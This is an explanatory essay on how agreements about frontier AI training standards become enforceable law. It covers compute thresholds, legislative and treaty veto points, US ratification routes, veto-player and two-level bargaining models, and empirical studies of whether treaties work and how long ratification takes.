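# Turning agreements on frontier AI training standards into binding law

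## How an agreement becomes law, and where it can stop

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are the large systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Since 2023, companies, political parties and governments have agreed on many texts about how developers should train, test and control these models, but few of those texts have become law that a regulator can enforce. Some of the reasons are specific to AI, but many come from the ordinary procedure for turning any agreement into law.

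Developers build a frontier model in two steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for good results on tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants during this second step. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

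A training standard applies while a model is still in development, whereas product safety law mostly applies once a firm puts something on sale. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for acting this early because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, when someone may already have stolen a copy. The paper also sets out what the duties might look like.

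### What a training standard can require

The mildest duty is for a company to tell the government that it plans a large training run. Belfield would add a risk assessment before the run starts, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already have to make one. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

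Other duties apply during the training run. Outside evaluators can test the model at intervals as it learns, and auditors can check data centres' usage reports for signs of undeclared runs. Security rules protect the weights, the file of learned numbers that is in effect the model. RAND, a US research institute, grades this protection from level 1 to level 5. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had yet reached level 3, which would probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee.

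An outside audit lets someone who does not work for the company check its account. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for US legislation that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). External evaluation is a young field, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) warn that evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods.

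Except for advance approval, these duties leave the decision to train with the company. A power to halt gives that decision to a public authority, so companies have more reason to resist it. Belfield wants governments to stop training runs that break the rules, such as runs they were not notified about. Amodei's outline includes government authority to block models that fail independent tests, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can be used to help develop its successor. California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended that the state be given the power to order a model shut down in an emergency. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports Newsom's recommendations but acknowledges that none of them is law yet.

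### Compute thresholds

A standard must also specify which developers it binds. Legislators have mostly based this on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, whereas nobody can reliably predict the model's abilities that early, and a compute threshold spares small developers the paperwork. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds: 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, set its threshold by training cost, at $100 million.

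The sum itself is short. Multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, by the operations each chip can perform per second at its peak, and by the share of that peak which the run achieves. Take 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Assume a peak of 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100 chip, and a run that achieves 40% of it:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

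This run crosses the European line on its 29th day and ends at three times that line, but below a third of 10^26. To reach 10^26 in the same 90 days, the company would need about 32,000 chips. The European Commission allows developers' estimates to be off by up to 30%, but an error of that size would not change which side of either line this run falls on.

Deciding what to count is harder. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of any non-public synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments and, when a new model learns by imitating a parent model (distillation), the compute used to train the parent. A strong model can therefore fall below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the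 ways around a threshold, and adds that existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

Proposals differ on what should happen when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that exceeding the threshold should only trigger notification and closer study, and that the results should then inform what the developer must do. Some proposals for international agreements instead ban training above the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds, and the level above which training is banned ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

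Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. More pretraining compute reliably meant a stronger model then, but reinforcement learning and distillation have weakened that link. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance marks. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from the Chinese technology site ITHome.

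David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would raise costs for smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says this is about 100 times less compute than leading models are trained with. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, weaken that comparison for at least one leading company, although "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to be well above 10^26. The figures do not resolve the concern about costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes from the same trend that someone must have the power to change whatever threshold a law uses.

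### Three kinds of pact

A pact (any text that several parties agree on, whether or not it binds them) can take three forms in this field, some closer to being law than others.

Companies and a government can agree directly, as when seven US companies gave commitments to the White House in July 2023. Such an agreement can be made within weeks because no legislature has to vote, but a company that breaks it ordinarily faces embarrassment and no legal penalty. An agreement gains force when a statute gives it a role. The EU does this through co-regulation. The AI Act sets the duty, and a code of practice, drafted with industry and others, describes a way to meet it. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must then show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act, and it can expect more requests for information.

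Political parties, or the chambers of a legislature, can agree on a bill. A bill binds nobody, but its negotiators, unlike companies and diplomats, control at least some of the votes needed to make it law.

States can agree with one another, as in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Such a pact places duties on governments, and each government must then impose them on the companies in its territory. States may also distrust one another, since any of them may see an advantage in cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors might deal with this. They would count the chips in each declared data centre and check a registry of what the chips had done. The data centre would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training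 run. Most of the methods the paper discusses still needed years of development when it was written.

### The stages, and what fails at each

Negotiating parties adopt an agreement when they settle its text, by signing it or voting for it in the body that drafted it. Negotiations can collapse before that point. The parties may also agree on wording so weak that no one could violate it, or choose a non-binding form, such as a declaration or a set of recommendations.

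Enactment makes the text binding law. A bill must pass every vote the constitution requires and usually needs a signature. A treaty needs ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound, which is separate from signing. A veto point is any stage at which a person or body can stop the text. California's SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Bills can also fail without a vote against them, because a committee never takes them up or the session ends. An executive order avoids these obstacles, but the next president can revoke it, as happened to Biden's order on AI.

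Entry into force is the date from which the text is law. For a statute, this date is normally fixed in advance, and before it arrives a court order could block the law or a new majority could repeal or postpone it. A multilateral treaty usually enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it, so a state can complete its own procedure and still have no treaty in force because too few others have ratified. Enactment of a treaty is therefore complete only when it enters into force.

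The date of application, from which companies must obey the duties, can come well after entry into force. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Such gaps give companies time to prepare and opponents time to seek a delay.

Enforcement is the use of legal power against those who do not comply. Laws can normally be enforced from the date they apply, but the EU set a later date for enforcement. The Commission's guidelines say its enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, so for a year companies had a duty that the Commission could not punish them for breaching. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual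 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator with these powers may still lack the staff to use them, or have only the developer's own figures to rely on.

### Implementing legislation

Even after enactment, an agreed text often has no effect inside a country without a further statute, decree or standard. These further texts are implementing legislation in the broad sense.

A treaty may need a national statute to bind companies. Suppose twenty states agree to require risk assessments before large training runs, but the agreement does not specify which office companies must submit them to or the fine for failing to do so. Each state's parliament would have to set those rules in law, and a parliament that dislikes the treaty can choose not to.

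A statute may in turn need a decree, a technical standard or a regulator. South Korea's AI law leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. In the EU, the code of practice is a stopgap until European standards bodies finish harmonised standards, and a company that follows those standards is legally presumed to comply. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may write common specifications instead. It must also adopt further acts on how it will carry out evaluations and set fines. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and a year later *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) was still discussing the choices the state faced in implementing it. Implementation work attracts less attention than a vote, and companies with technical staff are well placed to influence it.

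### How the United States joins an international agreement

The United States has three routes, and they differ in who can block them.

The first is a treaty in the constitutional sense, which the president negotiates and can ratify only if two thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it.

The president can instead submit an agreement to both houses of Congress, which can approve it by ordinary majorities, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. Unless Congress has agreed on a special procedure, it usually takes 60 senators to end debate. The advantage is that one act can approve the agreement and write it into domestic law.

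The president can make an agreement without a vote in Congress, but only under powers the president already holds from the Constitution or an existing statute. Those powers are ample for promises about what federal agencies will do, but they are a weak basis for imposing new duties on private companies. A later president can usually withdraw from the agreement.

A treaty may have no effect in American courts even after the Senate consents to it. The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but only a self-executing treaty takes effect as federal law on ratification. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States towards other countries but has no force in domestic law until Congress passes a statute to implement it.

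The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder, and the police had never told him of his right under a 1963 treaty to have his consulate notified. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between countries, held that the United States had violated this right for 51 Mexicans and had to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their refusal.

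Both sides agreed that the international judgment bound the United States, but they disputed whether it bound a court in Texas. The majority held that it did not, based on the words of the treaties. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the majority read as a promise of future action by the political branches, not an order to judges. The Charter's only remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Medellín's side also could not name one country that treated such judgments as binding in its own courts. The three dissenting justices would have given the judgment direct effect.

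The Court also rejected the president's directive. It held that Congress is responsible for turning a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, and that a president may not use such a treaty to override contrary state law.

If the parties to a treaty on AI training merely "undertake" to require audits of frontier developers, a company in California would have no duty under the treaty to be audited until Congress legislated. Until then, the president also could not use the treaty to displace California's own AI rules. The treaty would therefore need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and both chambers would have to pass a bill to implement it. Drafters could try to make the treaty self-executing, but the Senate would have to consent on those terms, and a later conflicting federal statute would still prevail over it.

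## What theory predicts about veto points and the strength of agreements

For decades, political scientists have studied hurdles such as the Senate's 60-vote rule and its two-thirds vote on treaties, mostly in the context of trade, labour law and arms control. Their theories make fairly definite predictions about how strict a law can be before someone blocks it. They also give a reason to be suspicious when everyone complies with an agreement.

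### Veto players and pivotal votes

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement the rules require before a policy can change, so every veto point has at least one. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the idea to compare countries that scholars had previously sorted into paired categories, such as presidential and parliamentary. He argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their preferences move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Internal unity matters because a divided chamber can form many different majorities, which gives more bills a chance of winning one.

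*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) argues that a supermajority rule reverses that effect, so a chamber that needs three fifths of its members can change more when they agree with one another. It also explains why simply counting veto players can mislead. If two players already have to agree, a third whose views lie between theirs will accept anything they both accept, so it adds no obstacle. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", and one example is a French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority. By contrast, when François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

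Tsebelis found that European governments with more veto players passed fewer significant labour laws. He also cites the Single European Act, which in 1987 replaced unanimity among the member governments with a qualified majority on many subjects, so that no single government could veto laws on them. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. But the same governments had just agreed that they wanted a single market, so the voting rule cannot fully explain the result.

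Congress is a harder case, because its parties do not vote as blocs and its rules create veto players that the Constitution does not mention. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so a minority can filibuster a bill, prolonging debate to keep it from coming to a vote. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) builds on this rule to argue that the deciding vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides the president's veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. Deadlock should therefore be normal even when one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, and the bills that do pass should usually have support from both parties. Tsebelis uses the same reasoning to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of important laws passed under unified and divided government.

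Krehbiel's model, as set out in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, treats lawmaking as a game with a fixed order of moves. The legislator in the middle proposes a bill or keeps the existing policy. The senator whose vote is needed to end a filibuster then decides whether to let the bill through. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto. Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga, who extend veto player theory to presidential countries, point out that studies of American and parliamentary lawmaking did not always share assumptions or even vocabulary. For a single issue, however, the two approaches fit together easily.

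### How strict a law can be

Take a scale of strictness for training standards. At 0 there is no duty at all, and at 10 developers need a government licence for every large training run. Every actor has an ideal point x on this scale and judges a bill by its distance from x. If the present law is 0, an actor prefers a bill b when b is closer to x than 0 is:

|b − x| < x, which holds when 0 < b < 2x

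A senator whose ideal strictness is 3 will thus vote for a bill of strictness 5, because the bill is two steps from that ideal and having no law is three steps away.

In this example, higher numbers represent stricter preferences. The House majority is at 6 and the president is at 1. With senators ordered from strictest to most lenient, the 60th is at 3 and the 67th, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, is at 2. The House can reach its own two-thirds majority when it needs to.

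| Actor | Ideal point | Bills the actor prefers to no law (0) | Bills the actor prefers to existing state laws (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 6 | everything above 0 | between 3 and 9 |
| 60th senator | 3 | between 0 and 6 | none |
| 67th senator | 2 | between 0 and 4 | between 1 and 3 |
| President | 1 | between 0 and 2 | anything below 3 |

A bill needs the support of the House, the 60th senator, and either the president or the 67th senator. Each prefers a bill to no law only if its strictness is below a certain limit: 12 for the House, 6 for the 60th senator, 4 for the 67th senator, and 2 for the president. Only bills with strictness below 4 can become law, because anything stricter would be vetoed and the 67th senator would not vote to override. The House majority, which wants a strictness of 6, does best to propose a bill just under 4 and override the president's veto.

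In this example, abolishing the filibuster would leave the ceiling at 4, because the 60th senator does not set it. A new president with an ideal of 5 would raise it, but only to 6, because the 60th senator would block anything stronger.

Now suppose that state laws already bind developers at strictness 3. Frontier developers are few and sell nationwide, so one large state's law can work almost like a national one. Every actor now compares a federal bill with 3 instead of 0, so an actor whose ideal strictness is x prefers bills between 3 and 2x − 3. The House majority wants a stricter law, the president and the 67th senator want a more lenient one, and the 60th senator wants exactly 3. No stricter or more lenient federal bill can pass, although three of the four actors want to change the law.

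The same deadlock holds for any existing law between 2 and 6. Below 2, enough people want to tighten it, and above 6 the House majority would at least consider loosening it. This is a problem both for people who hope state laws will push Congress to act and for opponents of those laws who hope Congress will replace them with something weaker. Such preemption would move the law down from 3, and both the House majority and the 60th senator would refuse.

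Tsebelis takes no side on whether deadlock is bad. Deadlock protects good and bad laws alike, so people's opinion of it tends to depend on their opinion of the existing policy. He also says that if a political system cannot change its laws in the usual way, judges and officials may make the rules themselves.

### Bargaining at home and abroad

International agreements add a second negotiation. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes a leader who negotiates with foreign governments and, at the same time, with legislators, ministries and interest groups at home. Each country's win-set is the set of deals that its domestic side would accept in a yes-or-no vote. The domestic side cannot amend the text because any change would reopen the talks abroad. A deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

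Putnam's concept of ratification includes more than a vote in parliament. If a government agrees on an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund but its country's trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed in his sense. Similarly, if inspectors needed AI companies' help to do their work, a few companies could defeat an agreement even after the legislature had approved it.

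A small win-set makes a deal less likely but gets the country that has it better terms. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam expects countries that need others least, such as the United States, to have the smallest win-sets, because failure to agree harms most of their citizens little. They should make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. Many of the leading AI developers are in the United States, so this prediction matters a lot for a treaty on training.

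Internal disagreement can make a country easier to negotiate with. Putnam imagines a country where 45% of the people whose approval counts would accept only deal A, 45% would accept only deal B, and 10% would accept either. Each deal then has 55% support, so the negotiators can settle on whichever suits the other country. If 90% had insisted on A, only A could have been ratified. This flexibility is possible only if a simple majority can ratify. Under the American two-thirds rule for treaties, the divided country could ratify neither deal.

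Putnam also distinguishes between governments that break an agreement because they gain by cheating and governments that cannot carry it out because their own side refuses. He calls the second case involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. In 1974 Congress reassured trading partners by guaranteeing a yes-or-no vote on the next agreement. Governments that fear involuntary defection by a partner will ask for more in return for signing, or will not sign.

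In the worked example, the ceiling on strictness is 2 for a treaty, half that for a statute. The 67th senator, whose vote completes the two thirds needed for a treaty as well as for a veto override, would accept anything below 4. But nobody can override a president who declines to negotiate or ratify a treaty, and this president accepts only strictness below 2.

A treaty can also offer restraint by foreign rivals, which no domestic bill can. Putnam uses the term synergistic linkage for a deal abroad that creates an option domestic politics alone could not produce, so that some opponents change their vote to get it. His main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1% of national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter to lift price controls on American oil. The governments carried out virtually the whole package. In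 each country, a minority inside the government had already wanted the step but needed foreign pressure to win. For AI, this suggests that an American president might gain votes for limits at home by negotiating equivalent limits on Chinese developers, provided senators believed China would comply.

### What successive stages do to the odds

Even a bill that sits below the ceiling has to survive every stage. A federal training standard faces about eight: a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, 60 votes on the Senate floor, an identical text from both chambers, the president's signature, the regulator's implementing rule, and a challenge in court. If the bill has an 80% chance at each, its chance of surviving all eight is

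0.8^8 ≈ 0.17

So a bill that looks likely to pass each stage has about one chance in six overall. This calculation is a useful check on optimism, but it holds only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. In politics they rarely are, because the same public mood, party leaders and lobbyists influence nearly all the stages.

Suppose that half the time the political climate is good and the bill has a 98% chance at each stage, and that half the time it is bad and the chance is 62%. The average at each stage is still 80%. But the chance of passing all eight is now

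½ × 0.98^8 + ½ × 0.62^8 ≈ 0.44

or more than two and a half times as high. Progress also becomes informative. A bill that has cleared four stages is probably in the good climate, and its chance of clearing the other four is about 82%. The independent version gives 41%.

Veto player theory gives another reason why outcomes at different stages are correlated. In the worked example, a bill that satisfies the 67th senator has already satisfied the 60th senator and the House majority, so three of the hurdles are really one. Sponsors can also try again. If they get two independent attempts at every stage, the chance of passing each stage rises to 96% and the chance of passing them all rises to 72%. Correlation can also hurt a bill, because a president whose veto is overridden still appoints the people who write the implementing rule and may make sure that it is late or weak.

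### Binding and non-binding texts

The parties to an agreement also decide how binding to make it. Scholars of international law commonly judge this by whether the text creates a legal obligation, how precisely it states the duty, and whether it lets an outside body, such as a court, interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong on all three, and soft law is weak on at least one. A ratified treaty can be rather soft if it obliges states to take whatever measures they think appropriate and appoints nobody to judge the result.

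Soft agreements are quicker to reach and take less control away from the parties. They also suit subjects such as frontier AI, where nobody is sure what a rule will do in practice. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, consider rival explanations for why states choose them. Sometimes states only need to coordinate, as when they settle on a common format for reports. No state gains by deviating, so penalties would be pointless. At other times states want to avoid the losses that sanctions cause, since sanctions between countries usually hurt both sides. If a state breaks a binding rule, everyone may end up worse off than they would have been under a non-binding one.

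A company pledge doesn't need legislative approval, but any company can refuse to sign it, so a pledge meant to include all the leading developers can't be stricter than the least willing of them will accept. Its drafters can set stricter terms only if they go ahead without that company.

Scholars disagree about whether soft law makes it easier to pass hard law later. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) treats the two as possible antagonists as well as alternatives and complements. In AI policy, a pledge could help or hinder a law. Companies that already follow the pledge may welcome a law that makes their rivals bear the same cost, but a government that does not want a law can cite the pledge to argue that none is necessary.

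### Why good compliance may show little

Research on treaties once seemed to show that states mostly keep their agreements and that enforcement has little to do with it. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes concluded that most violations come from vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or changed circumstances, and that talks, technical help and openness work better than sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties, but argue that this may only show that states choose treaties that ask little of them. They imagine a school board member who supported cuts to music teaching. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district with generous funding, counts equally few mistakes at both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not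 noticed that her own orchestras now play easier pieces.

The paper measures the difficulty of a treaty by its depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. This requires a guess about what they would have done, and any such guess is crude, according to the paper. Depth still distinguishes agreements that look similar as written. A duty to publish a safety policy has almost no depth for a company that already publishes one. A duty to meet RAND's security level 3 would have been deep in 2024, when no company met it, by Belfield's account.

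Depth matters because it increases the temptation to cheat. Let G be what a state gains in one year by cheating while the others comply, B the yearly benefit of the agreement compared with having none, and δ the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If cheating brings T years without the agreement, a state will comply only when

G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

Downs and colleagues apply this to two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty, with δ at 0.95. As the treaty gets deeper, G grows faster than B, so the punishment, T, must last longer. A 5% cut in tariffs needs a punishment of two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, which makes the sum in brackets 19, the deepest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%. They could sustain a deeper cut only with a harsher penalty.

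The historical evidence supports this, with some complications. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 needed no enforcement, and it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Trade rules gained stronger penalties as they became more demanding. The paper's most useful case for AI is oil pollution from tankers. Between 1954 and 1978, ships discharged three to over 30 times the legal limit. The rules then began to require particular equipment on board, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, because inspectors could check a tank much more easily than catch a discharge at sea and the penalty was large enough to matter. A training standard based on things an inspector can see, such as chips and security measures, should work better than one based on how carefully a company says it has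 thought about risk.

The paper's calculations are about states, which have no police force above them, but a domestic regulator faces a similar problem. If the regulator detects one violation in five, a fine deters only when it is more than five times what the company gains from the violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would then deter only violations worth less than 0.6% of annual turnover. A leading developer would probably fear a recall more than the fine.

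Downs and colleagues think that new technology, changed prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined, especially in trade. This concession weakens their case a little, but they reply that governments know how to write penalties, while nobody knows how to produce such changes on purpose.

### Where the models may go wrong

The worked example has one dimension, but real politicians trade across several. The obvious one here is national uniformity, since a company may accept a somewhat stricter law in return for having only one to obey. Suppose each of the four actors values a single national rule as much as moving the law u steps towards their ideal. With state laws at 3, the 60th senator will now accept any national rule between 3 − u and 3 + u, and so will the other three. If u is 1, any bill between 2 and 4 can pass, which ends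 the deadlock. Which end of the range becomes law depends on who writes the bill, because the others can only accept or reject it. But if the 60th senator wants states to be free to go further, u is negative for that senator and the range disappears. Much of the argument over preemption is, in effect, about whether each actor wants a single national rule and how strongly.

Other trades are unrelated to the agreement itself. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects to win their votes for the Panama treaty. Putnam notes that a concession's value depends on whether it sways someone who is undecided, so a small favour to a wavering senator can do more to secure ratification than a large benefit to the whole country.

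Preferences also change. Suppose a serious accident moves the 60th senator from 3 to 5 and the 67th from 2 to 4, while the president stays at 1. With no existing law, the ceiling rises from 4 to 8. If state laws already stand at 3, it reaches only 5, because the 67th senator compares a bill with those laws, which are 1 away from the senator's own position. Putnam's general rule is that the less people lose by having no agreement, the fewer agreements they will accept. State laws passed before an accident may therefore lead to a weaker federal law after it, though they would give the country some protection in the meantime.

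Politicians also don't know one another's limits as exactly as the example assumes. Putnam observes that negotiators who knew the win-sets for certain would never submit a deal that was going to fail. When ratification fails, somebody has usually misjudged the votes or preferred a public fight to a law. These theories are therefore better at showing which agreements cannot pass than at predicting which will.

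Finally, soft texts can harden without the veto players having to approve them again. Under EU-style co-regulation, regulators can ask for more in a later version of the code without another vote in parliament. This works only if a legislature has already passed the statute, so the difficult vote happens earlier and is about something less specific. Legislators may find it easier to accept a general duty than its details.

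### Predictions that the case records can test

- Strict duties, such as advance approval of training or a power to halt it, should drop out of a bill before it passes, and the person whose vote or signature the sponsors need most should be the one who objects to them.
- One-party control should help frontier AI bills much more in state legislatures without a 60-vote rule than in Congress.
- Once large states have binding laws, a federal bill should pass only if it also offers something other than a change in strictness, such as a single national rule.
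- Companies should keep the pledges that describe what they already do, and break or quietly drop the costly ones that carry no penalty.
- States should readily sign AI agreements that change little. Agreements that demand real restraint in training should be rare, and should appear only with inspection and a penalty attached.
- Stalled bills should revive after an accident, or after an election that replaces a pivotal actor, more often than after a redraft.
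- A voluntary code should become binding in practice where a statute already gives it a legal role, and should remain voluntary elsewhere.

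## What treaties in other fields show about ratification and implementation

Governments have little experience with AI treaties, but over 250,000 treaties exist on other subjects. Researchers have studied whether some of them had any effect and how long governments took to ratify them. Both kinds of study bear on a problem raised by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, which is that a treaty that demands real change needs penalties, but governments may refuse to join a treaty that has them.

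### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier research. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, who worked on the study.

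The earlier studies measured very different outcomes, so the team put them on a common scale, the Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. An estimate of 4 with a standard error of 2 gives a Z of 2, which is about where researchers stop attributing a result to chance. But a tiny effect in a huge sample can have the same Z as a large effect in a small one, so the pooled figures are better evidence of how consistently treaties worked than of how large their effects were.

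*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some results went the opposite way. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman think this could be because repressive governments join for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for breaking their word.

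For the five fields where treaties did badly, the team compared four mechanisms: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency, and enforcement through sanctions such as fines or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Trade treaties did well with or without it. One plausible reason is that trade partners can retaliate by raising their own tariffs, without any formal procedure, whereas a government would not respond to another's torture of prisoners by torturing its own. A state that caught a rival breaking a limit on AI training could retaliate by resuming its own large training runs, but it would then be abandoning the limit too.

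Small negotiations also did better than large ones, and Poirier puts the favourable size at fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large groups water down a text until everyone can accept it. Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. But economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, so it is hard to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the subject.

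Studies found the largest treaty effects when they measured at signature, much smaller effects at ratification, and none at entry into force, as Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier infers that negotiation itself, with its publicity and contact between governments, may matter more than the law that follows. If so, AI declarations that nobody ratifies could still have an effect. But governments also tend to sign treaties when they are already changing course, and measuring from signature would attribute that change to the treaty.

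### How long ratification takes

In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) measured the time from signature to entry into force for 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. These treaties have nearly uniform texts, so differences in delay come mostly from the countries. About half entered into force within two years. Roughly a fifth were still not in force in 2007, when the data end, including one that France and Chad had signed in 1960.

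The paper scores each country's approval procedure from 0, where no legislature has to consent, to 3, where a legislature must consent by supermajority, as in the United States. Each pair of countries gets the higher of its two scores. For pairs that score 0, the statistical model predicts that almost every treaty will be in force within five years. For pairs that score 2, where two chambers must approve by simple majority, it predicts that about half will be.

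A high hurdle to ratification does not always mean a long delay. After the United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992, the Senate approved it quickly, but the Russian parliament had still not approved it almost twenty years later. American negotiators told Haftel and Thompson that they expected their treaties to pass and that Russian objections had been "impossible to anticipate". Putnam calls this kind of failure, where negotiators cannot get a deal ratified at home, involuntary defection. Poor information seems to be part of the cause, since governments ratified faster when their political systems were more open and when they had ratified more of their earlier treaties.

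Treaties with many parties take longer. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) collects the dates for 51 environmental agreements adopted between 1958 and 2018. On average, they entered into force 4.73 years after adoption. Among states that ratified, half took more than 5.1 years from adoption. The 5.1-year figure understates the delay because it leaves out states that never ratified, and most states have ratified fewer than half of the 51 agreements.

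| Measure | Number of cases | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption to a state's signature | 2,891 | 1.36 years | 0.10 years |
| Signature to ratification by the same state | 2,483 | 3.84 years | 2.66 years |
| Adoption to a state's ratification | 4,467 | 8.11 years | 5.11 years |
| Adoption to entry into force | 49 | 4.73 years | 4.42 years |

Treaties vary widely in how long states take to ratify them. The median state that ratified the Paris climate agreement did so 328 days after adoption, compared with 4,812 days, or about 13 years, for a 1997 convention on shared rivers. The Paris agreement lets each country choose its own target, so joining commits a country to little, and governments have been slow to do even what it requires. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that new national plans were due in February 2025 and that only 57 of 194 parties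 had submitted one by September.

Spilker and Koubi tested the link between strictness and delay using 162 countries' ratification records for 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify treaties with "hard" features, and less likely to ratify any treaty when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority. This is discouraging because the results of Hoffman and colleagues suggest that, outside trade, enforcement is the only design choice that makes treaties work, and enforcement is also among the things that keep states from joining.

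### What such studies cannot show

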